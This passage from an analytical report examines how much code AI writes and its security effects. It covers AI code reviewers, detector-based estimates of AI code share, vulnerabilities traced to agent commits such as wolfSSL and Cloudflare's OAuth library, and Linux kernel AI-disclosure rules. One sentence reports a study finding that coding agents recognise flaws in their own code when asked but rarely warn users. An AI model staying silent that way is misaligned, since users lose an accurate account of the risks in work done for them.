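Reviewing capacity can grow too. Static analysis isn't limited by fatigue, and AI reviewers such as Sashiko, which checks changes to the Linux kernel, can read every change as it arrives. Models are often better at finding a flaw than at avoiding it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of code they had written, all with vulnerabilities that a mathematical solver had proved real, and recognised 70 as vulnerable (79%). *Secure Coding with AI* (Sami, 2025) reports similar results, with three newer models each detecting between 44 and 46 of the 56 vulnerabilities confirmed in the DevGPT snippets.

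If an AI reviewer caught 79% of the flaws in the example above and programmers fixed them, about 7 of the 32 would remain for the human reviewers, fewer than the 8 they faced when the team wrote a quarter as much code.

An AI reviewer may not do as well in practice. Both tests measured success on code already known to be vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. On real changes, every false alarm takes someone's time. A scanner had also already flagged the vulnerabilities in Sami's test, so they may be easier than average to find. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's review feature often missed serious flaws, including SQL injection, and commented mostly on style and typing errors. That was an early version of one product, and newer reviewers may well do better. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the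 model that wrote the code.

The review has to be a separate step because, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents can recognise flaws in their own code when asked to review it but rarely warn the user after writing it.

An AI review can also change where people look for problems in code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers received an AI-generated review as a starting point. They concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, reporting that developers with the AI review found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

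## How much public code AI writes, and where it sits

The number of flaws that AI adds to software depends partly on how much code it writes, and nobody can count that directly. Code written by a model looks much like code written by a person, and most programmers don't record which parts a model wrote. Researchers estimate the amount by training software to recognise a model's style, and some companies publish figures for their own code.

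### Python on GitHub up to the end of 2024

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, examined more than 30 million commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 160,000 developers on GitHub. Around 100,000 were in the United States, and the rest were sampled from China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The commits were made from 2019 through 2024, all in open-source Python projects.

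To train a classifier, the researchers needed human and AI functions that did the same jobs. They started with human-written functions from 2018, before any capable code-writing model existed, and added some later ones because programming styles change. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description alone. Using two models helped keep the new function from copying the original. The classifier learned to distinguish human from AI functions by their wording, their comments and how data moves between variables.

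The classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on functions it had not seen before, which means it gives a random AI-written function a higher score than a random human-written one 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from real conversations with models and on code from models released after 2024.

By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions that US developers created or substantially changed, up from about 5% in 2022. These figures come from *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by Complexity Science Hub, which led the research. It lists shares of 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China. The Chinese figure is less certain because many programmers there use Gitee, a rival to GitHub.

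The low share in 2022 suggests that the classifier doesn't often mislabel human code as AI-written. If it did, it would have found a lot of AI code even when few programmers had the tools. Assuming the 5% is a raw count, the classifier wrongly flagged at most about one in twenty human functions that year.

Daniotti and colleagues also estimated that when a developer went from no AI to the average US level of 29%, their commits rose by only 3.6%. Much of the AI-written code of 2024 therefore probably replaced code that people would have written anyway. However, commits are a crude measure of volume, and the researchers think errors in the classifier make their estimate too low. Agents may since have had a larger effect on output. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests had roughly tripled by April 2026.

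The 29% is nearly two years old and predates most use of coding agents. The researchers cite an estimate that Python makes up only about 17% of the code on GitHub. They sampled developers rather than projects, so a function in a personal experiment counts as much as one in a library that thousands of programs include. They did not measure the quality of the code.

### What company percentages count

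In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a much higher figure, saying in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that 75% of the company's new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The share had been 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google did not say whether it counts lines, characters or whole changes.

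The reported share of AI-written code can vary widely depending on what is counted. Suppose a team makes ten commits of 100 lines each (the numbers are invented). Programmers accept 50 lines from a model in each of eight commits, then rewrite 100 of those 400 lines by hand before merging. The company could truthfully report that AI contributed to 80% of the commits, that programmers accepted suggestions equal to 40% of the code, or that 30% of the merged lines came from the model.

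Daniotti and colleagues cite press reports from spring 2025, in which Microsoft and Amazon claimed rates similar to 29%, as a sign that their Python result may hold more widely. This evidence is weak because the companies may be counting something other than functions. Both also sell AI coding tools, which gives them a reason to prefer a high number.

Meta's goal for 2026 was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If every engineer committed the same amount, Meta could meet that goal with AI involved in just under half of its code, although Semafor described the company as aiming for levels similar to Google's.

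A survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, gives a figure from outside the largest companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the 1,149 technology professionals surveyed said AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their 2025 code. The figure relies on their own estimates and includes code that people wrote with a lot of AI help. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

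Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that by October 2026 Pichai no longer considered the percentage of code written by AI relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead. The percentage also becomes less useful for judging the risk of flaws as it approaches 100, because the total amount of code and the load on reviewers can keep growing after that.

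### The 1,000 most popular projects

These figures don't show which parts of a program contain AI-written code. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, investigated this in *AI Code in the Wild*. They ran an AI-code detector on files that changed between January 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. They also collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries, each pairing a vulnerable piece of code with its fix.

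The detector combines five existing programs built to spot AI-written prose. If the most cautious of the five classifies a file as AI-written with more than 90% confidence, the detector labels it AI-written. Otherwise, it averages all five scores, counting the most cautious program's score twice, and labels the file AI-written if the average is at least 0.53.

The share of files with an AI label was highest for TypeScript (45.43%), used mostly for websites and web applications, and C# (45.36%), common in business software and games. It was about a third for JavaScript, PHP and HTML, 27.33% for C, the main language of operating system kernels and small controllers, and 25.42% for Java. By file type, documentation had the highest share (38.64%), followed by core logic (34.45%), tests (22.31%), and configuration and data (9.65%).

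These numbers only partly match the paper's abstract, in which Wang and colleagues write that AI concentrates in tests, documentation, boilerplate and the "glue code" that connects other components, while core logic remains mostly human-written. About two-thirds of the core logic files are labeled human, but the AI rate for core logic is about one and a half times the rate for tests. The researchers sorted files by location and extension, so "core logic" may include plenty of boilerplate.

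### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of nearly 80,000 files, half written by people and half by AI, and tested the detector on the 70% they had not used to design it. The detector identified 72.2% of the AI-written files (its recall), and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI were AI-written (its precision).

These two scores also determine how often the detector wrongly flags human code. In a test with 1,000 AI files and 1,000 human files, it would correctly flag 722 AI files. If those are 71.6% of everything it flags, it flags about 1,008 files in total, and the other 286 are human. Its false-positive rate is therefore about 28.6%.

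About 29% of the files in a project with no AI-written code would still be labeled as AI-written. The rates for C and Java are lower than that.

If *p* is the true share of AI files, the share that the detector labels as AI should be:

observed = 0.722 × *p* + 0.286 × (1 − *p*)

Solving for the true share gives:

*p* = (observed − 0.286) / 0.436

For TypeScript this is (0.4543 − 0.286) / 0.436, or about 39%. The same calculation for the other groups gives these results:

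| Files | Labelled as AI | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.43% | 39% |
| C# | 45.36% | 38% |
| Documentation | 38.64% | 23% |
| Core logic | 34.45% | 13% |
| JavaScript, PHP and HTML | about 33% | about 10% |
| C | 27.33% | −3% |
| Java | 25.42% | −7% |
| Tests | 22.31% | −14% |
| Configuration and data | 9.65% | −43% |

A share can't be negative. For C and Java, a small error in the false-positive rate would explain the result, so the data are compatible with either no AI-written code or a modest amount in those languages. The −43% for configuration files is too far below zero to come from a small error, so the detector must wrongly flag far fewer than 28.6% of human configuration files. The benchmark's error rates also can't explain why the rate for systems languages fell to about 19% in early 2023.

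The detector's error rates also seem to vary between projects. If its recall were 72.2% and its false-positive rate 28.6% in every project, it should label between 28.6% and 72.2% of the files in any large collection as AI. But it labelled about 93% of files as AI in the ten projects with the highest AI rates, and only 4% in the ten with the lowest.

The benchmark's error rates may not carry over to the real projects, partly because of the files it contains. All the human files date from 2008 to 2010. The ten languages listed for them don't include C or TypeScript, and TypeScript wasn't released until 2012. The researchers also left out documentation and configuration files, the types with the highest and lowest AI rates in the real projects. The nearly 40,000 AI files are models' answers to 165 set tasks, and only 166 of the files are code for platforms and systems.

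So the test gives little idea of how often the detector wrongly flags TypeScript written by modern programmers. Many TypeScript projects use tools that format code automatically, and that regularity might cause a detector to classify human code as AI-written. If the detector wrongly flagged 40% of human TypeScript files, the corrected share would fall from 39% to about 17%. If it wrongly flagged 20% of human C files, the corrected share for C would rise from below zero to about 14%.

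The timing of the results is another reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, falling to around 55% in 2023 and 2024. They attribute the high early level mainly to how well AI handled tasks with plenty of training data, such as completing functions and writing boilerplate. But Copilot was only in preview for the first half of 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Daniotti and colleagues found AI in only about 5% of US Python functions that year. Wang and colleagues' detector found the most AI code before most programmers had the tools, so it is probably reacting to something else. Running it on the same projects' code from 2019 would have been a good test, but the data start in 2022.

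One of the researchers' tests also seems to conflict with their description of the detector. They say its first step can only add AI labels, so removing that step should never make it catch more AI files. But when they removed it, recall rose from 72% to nearly 100%, and the detector also flagged almost every human-written file. They may have changed something else too.

### Who introduced the vulnerabilities

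Wang and colleagues ran the same detector on the code changes linked to CVE entries, labelling each vulnerable piece of code and each fix as written by a human or by AI. They concluded that people had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities.

The detector has a false-positive rate of 28.6%, so it would label more than a quarter of the vulnerable pieces of code as AI-written even if people had written them all. The share reported as AI-written is below a quarter, so the result can't show that models introduced any of these vulnerabilities, though they may well have introduced some.

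A flaw fixed in 2024 may date from long before coding assistants existed, because flaws can go unnoticed for years. The Log4Shell code was eight years old when an engineer reported the flaw. Even a perfect detector would therefore find little AI-written code among old flaws. To learn whether models write riskier code than people, researchers would have to compare code of a similar age and purpose.

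The paper also gives each language a "net impact" score, which is AI's share of the vulnerabilities introduced minus its share of the fixes. If AI wrote 20% of the vulnerable code in some language and 15% of the fixes, the score would be +5 points. The published scores include:

| Language | Net impact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| C# | +7.6 |
| PHP | +4.9 |
| C++ | +2.7 |
| C | +2.5 |
| Scala | +1.1 |
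| Rust | +0.4 |

A positive score means AI has a larger share of the flaws than of the fixes, and the score was positive in every language. Wang and colleagues first interpret it that way, but later in the same section they take positive scores to mean that AI fixes more flaws than it introduces. They also report that AI's share of fixes exceeded its share of introductions for most of the period, by 3 to 5 points in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with positive scores in every language. The paper leaves open whether AI was adding or removing vulnerabilities on balance.

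Among types of weakness, AI labels were most common for CWE-1236 (50.7%) and CWE-916 (43.1%). In the official list, CWE-1236 covers programs that put untrusted text into a spreadsheet file, where it can run as a formula, and CWE-916 covers password hashes that are too quick to compute, though the paper gives both weaknesses different names. After the same correction, AI's shares are about 51% and 33%. The password result fits the laboratory tests in which Copilot often chose MD5. But these are the two highest rates among many types, and if either type has only a few dozen examples, chance could have put it at the top.

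The vulnerabilities with AI labels were about as severe as the others, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 compared with 7.1. Attackers could reach 86.8% of them over a network, compared with 80.8% of those with human labels. This difference may only exist because the detector applies its AI label more often to web code, which is usually online.

The results sections contain no measurements for two of the abstract's most worrying claims: that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, and that flaws introduced by AI last longer when review is shallow.

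### Systems code compared with web and application code

There is good evidence that AI writes a substantial share of application code. Programmers use Python mainly for web servers, data analysis and general applications, and by the end of 2024 models were writing more than a quarter of new Python functions in the US. The figure for TypeScript could be higher, but it depends on a detector that nobody tested on human-written TypeScript.

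There is no comparable estimate for C and other systems languages. Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that systems programmers are more cautious with AI because mistakes have worse consequences. But this doesn't explain why the detector's rate for Java is 20 percentage points lower than for C#, since the two languages are very similar and businesses use both for much the same kinds of software. Either the popular projects in each language are very different, or the detector responds to some feature of the code other than AI authorship. These explanations could also apply to the gap between C and TypeScript.

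Suppose AI writes 75% of a large company's new code, as in Google's figure, and 40% of all the company's new code is in systems languages. Even if AI wrote all the code in other languages, that would account for only 60 of the 75 percentage points. The other 15 would have to be systems code, so AI would be writing at least 37.5% of the company's new systems code. Nobody outside Google can do this calculation with real numbers because Google did not break down its percentage by language.

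Public evidence on systems code has to come from other records, such as a census of 180 million repositories and Linux kernel commits in which programmers declare that they used AI. Declarations remove the need to guess from coding style whether AI was used, but they leave out anyone who uses it without saying so.

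## Known vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally adds a line to each commit naming Claude as co-author, and some other agents commit under their own accounts. The Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at the Georgia Institute of Technology uses these signatures to find published vulnerabilities that began in AI-written code. This avoids guessing from style whether AI wrote the code, which undermined Wang and colleagues' vulnerability figures. The lab's public tracker, *Vibe Security Radar*, listed 78 such cases by 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical in severity.

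### How the radar traces a flaw to a commit

The radar starts from advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability and the versions it affects. For each advisory, it looks for the commit that fixed the vulnerability. Most open-source projects keep their history in Git, which stores the author, date and message of every commit. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Running it on the lines the fix replaced, as they stood just before the fix, should identify the commit that introduced the flaw.

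Suppose a shop's website builds a database query by joining strings, and a programmer fixes it in 2026 by switching to a parameterised query. Git blame shows that the old line came from a commit in August 2025. If that commit's message names Claude as co-author, the vulnerability becomes a candidate for the radar.

Git blame can attribute a vulnerability to the wrong commit. If a person wrote a vulnerable query in 2019 and an agent renamed a variable on the same line in 2025, git blame shows the agent's commit. When a fix only adds a missing check, there is no old line to blame, so the search has to start from nearby code.

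The Vibe Security Radar project says it therefore adds a further step, using an AI model to identify the flaw from the fix and then assess whether each signed commit caused it. The project drops a case if the model rates all the signed commits as unrelated or unlikely causes. It acknowledges that both the blame step and the model's assessment are sometimes wrong.

### What share of vulnerabilities this is

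The monthly count rose quickly. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 cases for the second half of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Part of the rise probably comes from growth in AI-written code. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, told the magazine that Claude Code alone made over 4% of the previous month's public commits on GitHub. A shift towards tools that label their code as AI-written would also raise the count, even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

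By 24 March the radar had scanned 46,831 advisories but had a fix for only 24% of them, or about 11,240. It can't trace a flaw without a fix, so the share of traceable cases is:

78 / (0.24 × 46,831) ≈ 0.7%

That is about one in 144. As with the CVE entries that Wang and colleagues examined, many of these advisories probably concern code that is older than the agents, so comparing this figure with Claude Code's 4% of commits doesn't show that AI-written code is safer.

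AI may also have written the code in some of the other 99.3% of cases. Zhao says in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that "we could not detect AI involvement in those cases."

Signatures can miss much of coding agents' work. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. They compared the commits they found with an existing collection of agents' pull requests.

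| Agent | Pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Commits with a trace, to autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex opened far more pull requests than any other agent but left almost no trace in commits. Projects often "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one, which can remove the agent's name. Georgia Tech SSLab tries to recover the original commits from GitHub, but this can't help with Copilot's inline suggestions, which leave no trace. Claude Code appears most often on the radar, which Zhao attributes mostly to it always leaving a signature.

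Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. The main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people control through chat apps. It has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding. Its developers have removed most of the signatures, so the radar can confirm only about 20 cases.

If AI wrote the faulty code behind all 300, OpenClaw alone would account for about 280 of the 330 to 630 cases that the estimate adds. The multiplier therefore depends heavily on how typical OpenClaw is, and it may not be typical, because its signatures are hidden and it has hundreds of advisories.

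### Where the traced cases are

The radar's headline figures don't separate infrastructure from small applications, but the ten newest cases in late March give a rough idea of the split. Five were in OpenClaw. Four were in other programs written in TypeScript, JavaScript or Go: MyTube, PDFME, Anchorr and qui. Only one, in the encryption library wolfSSL, was clearly in infrastructure. Because half of the ten came from a single project, they are weak evidence about the other 68.

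The list also leaves out most small applications. A company that finds a vulnerability in its own website usually fixes it without requesting a CVE number or publishing the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports 1,186 validated vulnerabilities, 15 times the radar's total, in 200 publicly deployed vibe-coded applications.

### The wolfSSL case

wolfSSL encrypts connections, often on small embedded devices, and its wolfCrypt component does the cryptography. CVE-2026-3503 affects wolfCrypt's versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Devices use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to sign messages.

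A device makes an ML-KEM key from two seeds, one public and one secret. wolfCrypt stored both in one block of memory and found each using a pointer, which holds a memory address. An attacker who corrupts the pointer to the secret seed at the right moment can make the device build its key from predictable data.

In *When Randomness Isn't Random*, Valsaraj, Ravi and colleagues (2025) fired a laser at a microcontroller to recover ML-KEM keys and messages and forge ML-DSA signatures, with success rates of up to 100%.

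Vibe Security Radar's *CVE-2026-3503* (2026) traces the flaw to a commit made on 5 March 2025 by Devin, a coding agent from Cognition. The commit, titled "Update Kyber APIs to ML-KEM APIs" (Kyber is the earlier name for ML-KEM), created the file `wc_mlkem.c`, which placed the two seeds side by side in memory. The later fix moved the secret seed to separate storage and added a check that the copy was correct. The model GPT-5.4 verified Devin's role with 95% confidence.

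According to the same page, however, people had already used this design in wolfSSL's older Kyber code. The radar still counts the case because its rules treat a reimplementation as new vulnerable code. Valsaraj and colleagues found the same style in PQM4, LibOQS and PQClean, three other widely used collections of cryptographic code. They published their attack in October 2025, seven months after Devin's commit, so a careful person doing the same update would probably have kept the old design too. The CVE also covers ML-DSA, but the radar traces only the ML-KEM file to AI.

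Calling the flaw AI-introduced is misleading, because Devin copied a weakness from human-written code into a new file. SSLab calls its total "a strict lower bound", but that is true only if every case it counts belongs in the total, and this one is debatable.

The immediate danger was small. wolfSSL's *Fault injection attack with ML-DSA and ML-KEM on ARM* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 4.3 out of 10, because the attack is complex and requires physical access to the device. A US government assessment attached to the record lists no known exploitation. wolfSSL rated the flaw "Low" in the notes for version 5.9.0, which fixed it. But physical access is a more realistic threat for embedded devices than for servers, since an attacker can often buy the same device or take one from a public place.

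The case is better evidence of how far AI-written code has spread. By spring 2025 a coding agent had written a file that generates keys in an encryption library for embedded devices.

### Cloudflare's OAuth library

In 2025, Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, published a library for OAuth, a standard that lets one service give another limited access to a user's account. Cloudflare's engineers had written the library largely with Claude, and the company said they had reviewed Claude's output thoroughly, with particular attention to security.

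The library still had two vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers that year. After a user approves access, the library sends the browser back to an address given in the request. In CVE-2025-4143, the library didn't check that the application had registered that address, so an attacker could steal a user's credentials. CVE-2025-4144 let an attacker bypass PKCE, a protection against stolen login codes.

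According to Cloudflare, the library's author knew the check was required and had thought about it a lot, but forgot to make sure it was in the code. This doesn't settle whether Claude or the engineer was responsible, since Claude hadn't written the check and the engineer, though an expert, didn't notice it was missing. This example is more worrying than wolfSSL because checking the return address is a basic rule of OAuth, while the laser attack was new research.

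### Reverts and later bug fixes

Two well-documented cases can't show whether AI-written changes generally turn out worse than human ones. Khosravani and Mockus looked for signs of trouble across many ordinary commits, measuring how often someone later reverted, or undid, a commit and how often an agent's commit came just before a person's bug fix in the same file.

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted in the same projects | Agent commits just before a human bug fix, relative to chance |
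|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, and agents and people were equally likely to make the change just before a bug fix, 30% of the human fixes would follow a Claude Code commit. A ratio of 0.33 in the last column means that only about 10% do.

These results are evidence against the idea that agents fill projects with obviously broken code. OpenHands is the exception on reverts. Khosravani and Mockus suggest this may be because it is used more in new projects, where people experiment more. But reverts reveal little about security, because people rarely undo a change that seems to work. Programmers also often fix a mistake with a new commit instead of reverting the old one.

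The bug-fix ratio has more serious problems. It counts only fixes by people, so it leaves out any bug that Claude Code both introduces and repairs. There could be many of these, because 55% of Claude Code's commits have messages that mention fixing bugs, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. People and agents may also tend to work on different files, in which case a human fix would usually follow another human commit, whatever the quality of the agent's code.

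Khosravani and Mockus give another reason for calling this result their weakest evidence. Their database lacks 15% to 46% of recent commits, so the commit that appears to precede a fix often isn't the one that did. They checked their method against line-by-line blame for 357 pairs of fixes and files, and in 99% of cases the two agreed on whether a person or an AI had made the earlier change. But line-by-line blame attributed only about four of those changes (1.1%) to AI, so a method that labeled every change human would also have agreed about 99% of the time.

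Scans of the code itself are less favourable, at least for the vibe-coded commits in *SWE-chat*, which had a much higher rate of security findings. Commits written jointly by a person and an agent had 0.15 findings per 1,000 lines, close to the 0.12 for people working alone. This fits the idea that the amount of human involvement matters more than whether AI was used.

### What AI commits leave behind

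*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what happens to AI-written code after it enters a project. It covers 302,579 commits signed by five tools (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Liu and colleagues ran static analysis on each changed Python, JavaScript or TypeScript file before and after the commit to separate new issues from old ones. They then checked whether each new issue remained in the latest version of the project.

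| Type of issue | Number introduced | Share of all issues | Commits that introduced any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

Code smells, such as unused variables, make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it, so the total of 484,366 issues greatly overstates the danger. About 91% of the commits introduced no detectable issue, and only 1.7% introduced a security issue. The correctness issues came from a small number of commits, which averaged more than 17 each.

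Many of the security issues are risky patterns rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. The most common, with 8,677 cases, was building a file path in a way that might let an attacker reach other folders, depending on where the path comes from. In a clearer case, Copilot added a function to Microsoft's data-formulator project that pasted a user-supplied table name straight into an SQL query, and the code stayed there for several weeks. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues of all types by hand and judged about 86% to be real.

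AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. This ratio is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which Liu and colleagues left out because they couldn't be sure that unsigned commits were written without AI. Human commits might well show a similar imbalance, since projects tend to grow and new code brings new issues whoever writes it.

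Even work meant to improve security can add weaknesses. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran a scanner on 675 pull requests in which agents dealt with security matters. It found at least one new issue in 104 of them (15.4%). More than a third of the findings were regular expressions (text-matching patterns) that can take an extremely long time on certain inputs, which an attacker might exploit to make a program hang. Projects merged just over half of the 675 pull requests, including many of the flawed ones.

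Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could follow were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. If projects removed issues at a steady pace, a much smaller share of the older ones would remain. Programmers seem to remove most issues soon after they appear and leave the rest, although the older issues came from earlier tools and perhaps from different projects.

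The true survival rate may be somewhat higher, because an issue counts as gone if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file. The 22.7% figure also covers all types of issue, nine-tenths of them code smells, so it may not apply to security flaws.

In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable and crashed whenever it ran. The maintainers took 42 days to fix it. In December 2024, Devin also added a web request to a search tool without setting a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the server never replied. That code was still there when the researchers checked the latest version.

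## The Linux kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and what each program may do. The Linux kernel runs on most servers, every Android phone and many embedded devices, such as routers and televisions. An attacker who exploits a flaw in it can often take over the rest of the machine. The kernel is mostly written in C, and Wang and colleagues' detector gave no usable estimate of AI use for that language. But kernel developers keep unusually good records, and for most of 2026 those records included a tag for AI assistance.

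A change to the kernel, called a patch, begins as an email to the mailing list of the subsystem it affects, such as networking or storage. The subsystem's maintainers review it, run some checks and add it to their own copy of the code. During a "merge window", Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, pulls the accepted patches from the maintainers into the main version, known as mainline. Several weekly release candidates precede the final release. Maintainers also copy important fixes into stable branches, which are earlier releases that phone makers and server operators still use. Review is the bottleneck in this process, and *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 55% of patches over the past year got no response.

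### The rules on AI assistance

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk about using a large language model (LLM) to write a kernel patch. The talk surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes the argument that followed. Most developers wanted a permanent tag on such patches. Kees Cook said it would help anyone who later had to find everything a particular tool had written, and Steve Rostedt thought it could reveal patterns in a tool's bugs. Jakub Kicinski replied that the information mattered only during review and that a tag was "just free advertising" for the tool. Mark Brown worried that some people would use AI without disclosing it, whatever the rules were.

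The kernel's senior maintainers discussed the question at their annual summit that December. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a person must take responsibility for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and contributors should disclose their tools. Levin's written guidance was added to the kernel's documentation on 6 January 2026 and shipped with Linux 7.0. It barred AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person vouches for a patch, and asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model.

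In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the model's name added "little or no useful information". Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, noted in the discussion of the patch that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before applying patches. When another developer proposed dropping the tag altogether, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected, calling it "useful already for many patches in my subsystems" in a message quoted by Jori Koolstra (2026).

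In August Kroah-Hartman set a stricter rule for staging, an area for drivers that don't yet meet the kernel's standards, where many newcomers start. He announced that he would not take staging patches that an LLM had written or helped to write, except security fixes that the sender had tested on the hardware the driver controls (gregkh 2026).

Torvalds has been more welcoming. He wrote in July that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). In October he credited Claude Code in eight of his own patches, which reduce the kernel's work when many threads read the same file (Rudra, 2026, *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*).

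At their next summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers agreed to abandon the tag, and the project removed it from the guidance five days later. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives the figures behind the decision. Of a record 18,533 changes in the 7.3 development cycle, 1,884 (about 10%) carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors used LLMs. Some had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use for fear of a backlash.

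Corbet told the summit that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. In July, Vlastimil Babka had said that enforcement was impossible because people could deny using AI (quoted in Stoakes, 2026). Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and summit attendees suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches.

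### Tracing flaws without the tag

A kernel fix normally has a "Fixes" tag naming the commit that introduced the bug. Researchers can therefore usually trace a bug to its origin without the guesswork that the Vibe Security Radar needs. While the Assisted-by tag was in use, that commit might also show whether AI had helped.

A cover letter is a poor substitute because it usually doesn't become part of the commit, so an investigator would have to find the original email in the mailing list's archive. Single patches don't usually have a cover letter, and Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, estimates that 61% of the kernel's security fixes stand alone. The blog post *Corporate Linux* (LPAR, 2026) complains that when terrible defects turn up, "nobody can readily determine" whether AI-generated code caused them.

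But the tag would not have solved this problem either. If AI had helped with half of the changes in the 7.3 cycle (an invented figure), the tag would have identified only one in five of them, and it had not named the model since July. Someone who discovered that one model often leaves out a certain check could not have used the tag to list that model's patches. They would have had to search the code for the missing check, which works no matter who or what wrote the code.

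The tag is more useful for statistics. Commits made before October 2026 keep their tags, so researchers can still track how often those commits need fixes.

### Sixty fixes from one prompt

Kroah-Hartman tested AI-generated patches in early 2026. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026), he gave a model what he called "a really stupid prompt" and got back 60 problems, each with a fix. About a third of the fixes were wrong, though they pointed to a "relatively real problem". The other two-thirds were right but needed tidying, better descriptions and some work to fit them into the kernel.

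Roughly 20 of the 60 patches were wrong before any review. This was one informal trial, and a wrong patch may just fail to fix the bug without creating a new one. Still, the trial shows how easily one person can produce a lot of review work. Kroah-Hartman could tell which 20 were wrong, but a newcomer who submitted all 60 might not be able to.

In August he wrote that even with the best tools, at least a third of the results from searches for security problems were "flat out wrong or harmful". This figure concerns suspected security problems, whereas the earlier one concerned a single batch of patches, so their similarity doesn't show that the tools had stopped improving.

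### The surge of fixes in 2026

The second release candidate for Linux 7.3 was unusually large. Torvalds wrote that this might be random, "but we'll obviously all blame it on AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*). Beale's paper, dated 30 November 2026, gives a better idea of what changed that year. It covers the kernel's full history of about 1.5 million commits, including 146,703 with a usable Fixes tag and 18,726 that fix a vulnerability with a CVE number. AI models gathered and analysed the data under Beale's direction and wrote almost all of the paper.

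Developers made about 3,000 CVE fixes a year in 2024 and 2025, then 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026. The kernel project assigns a CVE number to any fix with a plausible security consequence, so many of these flaws may be impossible to exploit. Fixes of all kinds rose from about 1,200 a month in 2025 to between 2,300 and 3,200 a month from April to September 2026.

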